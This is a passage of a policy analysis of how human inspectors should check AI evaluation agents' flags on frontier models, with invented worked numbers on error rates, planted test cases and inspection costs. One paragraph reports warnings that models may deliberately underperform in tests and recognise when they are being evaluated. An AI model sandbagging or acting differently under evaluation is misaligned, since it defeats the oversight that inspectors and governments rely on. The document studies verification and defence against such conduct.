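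An inspector who clears a dangerous model may never find out, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it when the patient returns. Uneventful experience leads people to check less, so inspectors will plausibly check less over time. How quickly is unknown, because Stein expects the decline to happen over months or years but offers no measurements, and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review.

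Hardly any of the experiments included someone trying to get an error past the reviewer, so they provide the least evidence about how the tested party's interests would affect an inspection. A state has a reason to contest every flag against its model, whether true or false, and no reason to mention a violation that the agents missed. Its objections would therefore give inspectors a second check on false flags but not on missed violations. Inspectors might also, with good reason, distrust the results more if the company supplied the agents, as Choussat and Khoja's proposal allows.

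Scher and Thiergart warn that developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately underperform in tests. The transcripts might then show no violation, however carefully an inspector read them. They think it may be impossible to prove that an evaluation has revealed the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concludes that evaluations can show only that something needs further investigation, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the most demanding level of AI audit, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

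The consequences of a false accusation have long been a concern in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice if another member challenges it, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) attribute this kind of restraint to violators having powerful patrons. Governments, not inspectors, make these decisions, but an inspector would know what a confirmed flag could lead to.

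The rule for obeying a fire alarm also applies to upholding a flag, with a false accusation in place of a needless engine shutdown. Suppose 68% of the agents' flags are right, as in the example below. An inspector who knows nothing else should then dismiss all of them if a false accusation is more than about 2.1 times as bad as dismissing a real violation. Even an inspector with no algorithm aversion could therefore leave real violations unreported because of the political damage a false accusation would do.

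An inspectorate could reduce this problem by making its first response to a flag less drastic. Baker and colleagues list steps that escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a pause in computing. If an unnecessary request for clarification does a tenth as much harm as dismissing a real violation (an invented ratio), the request is worth making whenever the chance of a violation is above about 9%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let anomalies in computing use trigger inspections automatically. This would remove one obstacle to inspections, the need for one state to accuse another, but false alarms from the monitoring system could then send inspectors to innocent states.

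Inspectors will probably accept false all-clears more often than they uphold false flags. Rarity, length and political repercussions all make an all-clear easier to accept, while the state's objections and the risk of a false accusation make a flag harder to uphold. This ranking seems fairly safe, but the rate of each error can't be estimated from existing studies.

### One inspection in numbers

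As an invented example, suppose the evaluation agents produce 2,000 transcripts of a declared model, and 40 of them show a violation. The agents flag 50 transcripts, 34 correctly and 16 wrongly, so six violations remain among the 1,950 unflagged transcripts.

An inspector reads only the flagged transcripts, upholds all 34 correct flags and catches 60% of the wrong ones. About six false findings get through, and the inspector also misses the six violations that were never flagged. The inspector therefore reports about 40 violations, which matches the true number, so comparing the totals would not reveal either kind of error.

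Now suppose that the inspector also reads a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts without knowing the agents' verdicts. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the six missed cases is

1 − (1650/1950 × 1649/1949 × … × 1645/1945) ≈ 63%.

The inspector also has to recognise the violation. If the inspector spots 70% of the violations they read, each missed case has a chance of 300/1950 × 0.7, or about 10.8%, of coming to light. The chance of finding at least one is then

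1 − (1 − 0.108)⁶ ≈ 50%.

So an inspector who reads 300 extra transcripts has an even chance of finding at least one of the six cases the agents missed. Finding nothing is weak reassurance, since it would happen about 6% of the time even if the agents had missed 25 cases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six cases, the inspector would need to read about 1,100 unflagged transcripts.

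Reading all 2,000 transcripts without the agents would not solve the problem either. An inspector who spots 70% of violations would find 28 of the 40, fewer than the agents' 34.

### How well planted errors measure the inspector

The 60% and 70% in this example are assumptions, and a real inspectorate would have to measure them. It could plant 20 flags it knows to be false among the transcripts. If the inspector catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be quite different.

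The usual 95% interval runs from the lowest rate that could plausibly produce 12 or more catches to the highest that could plausibly produce 12 or fewer. The lower end is the value of p at which

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k from 12 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. The upper end comes from the same sum over k from 0 to 12. The interval is about 36% to 81%. Applied to the 16 wrong flags, that means anywhere from three to ten false findings could get past the inspector.

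The test can therefore identify someone who has almost stopped checking, but it can't tell a mediocre inspector from a good one. Narrowing the margin of error to about ten percentage points on either side would take roughly 92 planted false flags. Measuring how well the inspector finds missed cases would take a similar number of planted violations.

Stein recommends tracking over time how well reviewers catch planted errors and how often they change the AI's findings. The planted errors are the better measure, because a drop in changes could mean either that reviewers have become careless or that the AI has improved.

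### The order of work and its price

Checking flagged transcripts finds errors faster than reading the sample does. If a transcript takes an hour to read (another invented figure, since transcripts vary widely in length), the inspector spends 50 hours on the flagged transcripts and removes about ten false findings, or one per five hours. Reading the sample takes 300 hours and finds an average of 0.65 missed cases, or about one per 460 hours.

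That comparison understates the sample's value. If all six missed cases came from the same blind spot, finding one could lead inspectors to the other five. In this example, the 34 correct flags already show that the model broke the rules, so the missed cases matter mainly if they are of a more dangerous kind. If the agents had flagged nothing, the conclusion would depend entirely on what they had missed. An inspectorate should therefore spend a larger share of its hours on unflagged transcripts when the agents raise fewer flags, although inspectors are most tempted to finish early when a report has no flags.

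These considerations favour the following order:

1. A colleague draws the random sample, mixes it with the flagged transcripts and the planted cases, and removes all labels.
2. The inspector reads the mixture and records a verdict on each transcript.
3. The inspector sees the agents' verdicts and the lines they cite, and may revise.
4. A second inspector judges the transcripts still in dispute, without seeing either verdict.
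5. If the sample reveals a missed case, the agents search all the transcripts again for others like it.
6. The inspector reads the agents' summary last, and the inspectorate asks the state for clarification before accusing it of anything.

Mixing the transcripts makes violations more common in what the reader sees, which should counteract the prevalence effect. Among the unflagged transcripts alone, one in 325 contains a violation. Adding the flagged transcripts and 20 planted violations raises the rate to about one in seven.

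A second inspector is included because blind judgement can also do harm. If the first inspector recognises 70% of the real violations and clears 60% of the false flags, they will disagree with the agents on ten correct flags and ten wrong ones. An inspector who always stuck to their first verdict would therefore reject as many real violations as false findings. Seeing the cited lines should resolve some of these disagreements, but people often stick to their first answer.

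| Reading | Hours | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged transcripts | 50 | About ten of the 16 false findings removed |
| 300 unflagged transcripts | 300 | An even chance of finding a missed case |
| 20 planted false flags and 20 planted violations | 40 | A rough catch rate for each kind of error |
| Second reading of up to 20 disputed flags | 20 | A fresh judgement where inspector and agents disagree |

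The total is about 410 hours, or roughly ten working weeks for one person, not counting writing the planted cases. An inspectorate could save nearly 50 hours by checking only the lines cited in each flag, at two minutes apiece. But then the inspector would know which transcripts the agents had flagged, and would read the sample expecting to find nothing.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for international nuclear and chemical inspectors, and at $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The 410 hours of reading would cost about $21,000 at a salary of $105,000, or about $99,000 at $500,000. Either is cheap for checking a model that could threaten other countries. Finding enough inspectors would be harder than paying them, because each could complete only four or five such inspections a year and AI companies would be trying to hire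 them.

### What each view would change

If experts stop checking once a machine has proved reliable, the assumed catch rates will not last. If both rates halved after a year, about 11 false findings would get through instead of six, and the chance of finding a missed case in the sample would fall from 50% to 28%. An inspectorate that held this view would plant cases continuously, tell inspectors at once when they missed one, and not exempt long-serving staff. It would also let trainees experience the agents' failures, because Stein cites a 2012 review that found this more effective in aviation training than warnings alone.

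If trained experts calibrate their trust in the agents, the inspectorate should give them more choice about what to read. Instead of reading 300 random transcripts, they could pick the 200 unflagged ones that look most suspicious and read another 100 at random. If one of the six missed cases is among their 200, the chance of finding at least one rises from 50% to about 76%. If none is, the chance falls to 22%. The benefit depends on experts knowing where the agents tend to fail, which they can't learn without feedback. A state that could predict the experts' choices would also try to keep its violations out of the 200, so some transcripts should always be chosen at random.

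If the conditions of review determine how well inspectors check machine findings, the inspectorate should spend its money on making each check easier. If better search tools and clearer transcripts cut the reading time per transcript from an hour to 20 minutes without lowering the 70% detection rate, the same 300 hours would cover 900 unflagged transcripts, and the chance of finding a missed case would rise to about 90%. The inspectorate should also limit each inspector's caseload and require as much paperwork to uphold a finding as to reject it.

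An inspectorate could use its planted cases to find out which view fits its staff. Catch rates that fell with months on the job would support the first view. The second would gain support if inspectors spent their time on the kinds of transcript where the agents erred most, and caught most of those errors. Catch rates that varied mainly with caseload and reading time would support the third. To show that a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% was unlikely to be chance, an inspectorate would need about 95 planted cases before the fall and 95 after it, so a small one would have to pool its inspectors' results and wait several years.
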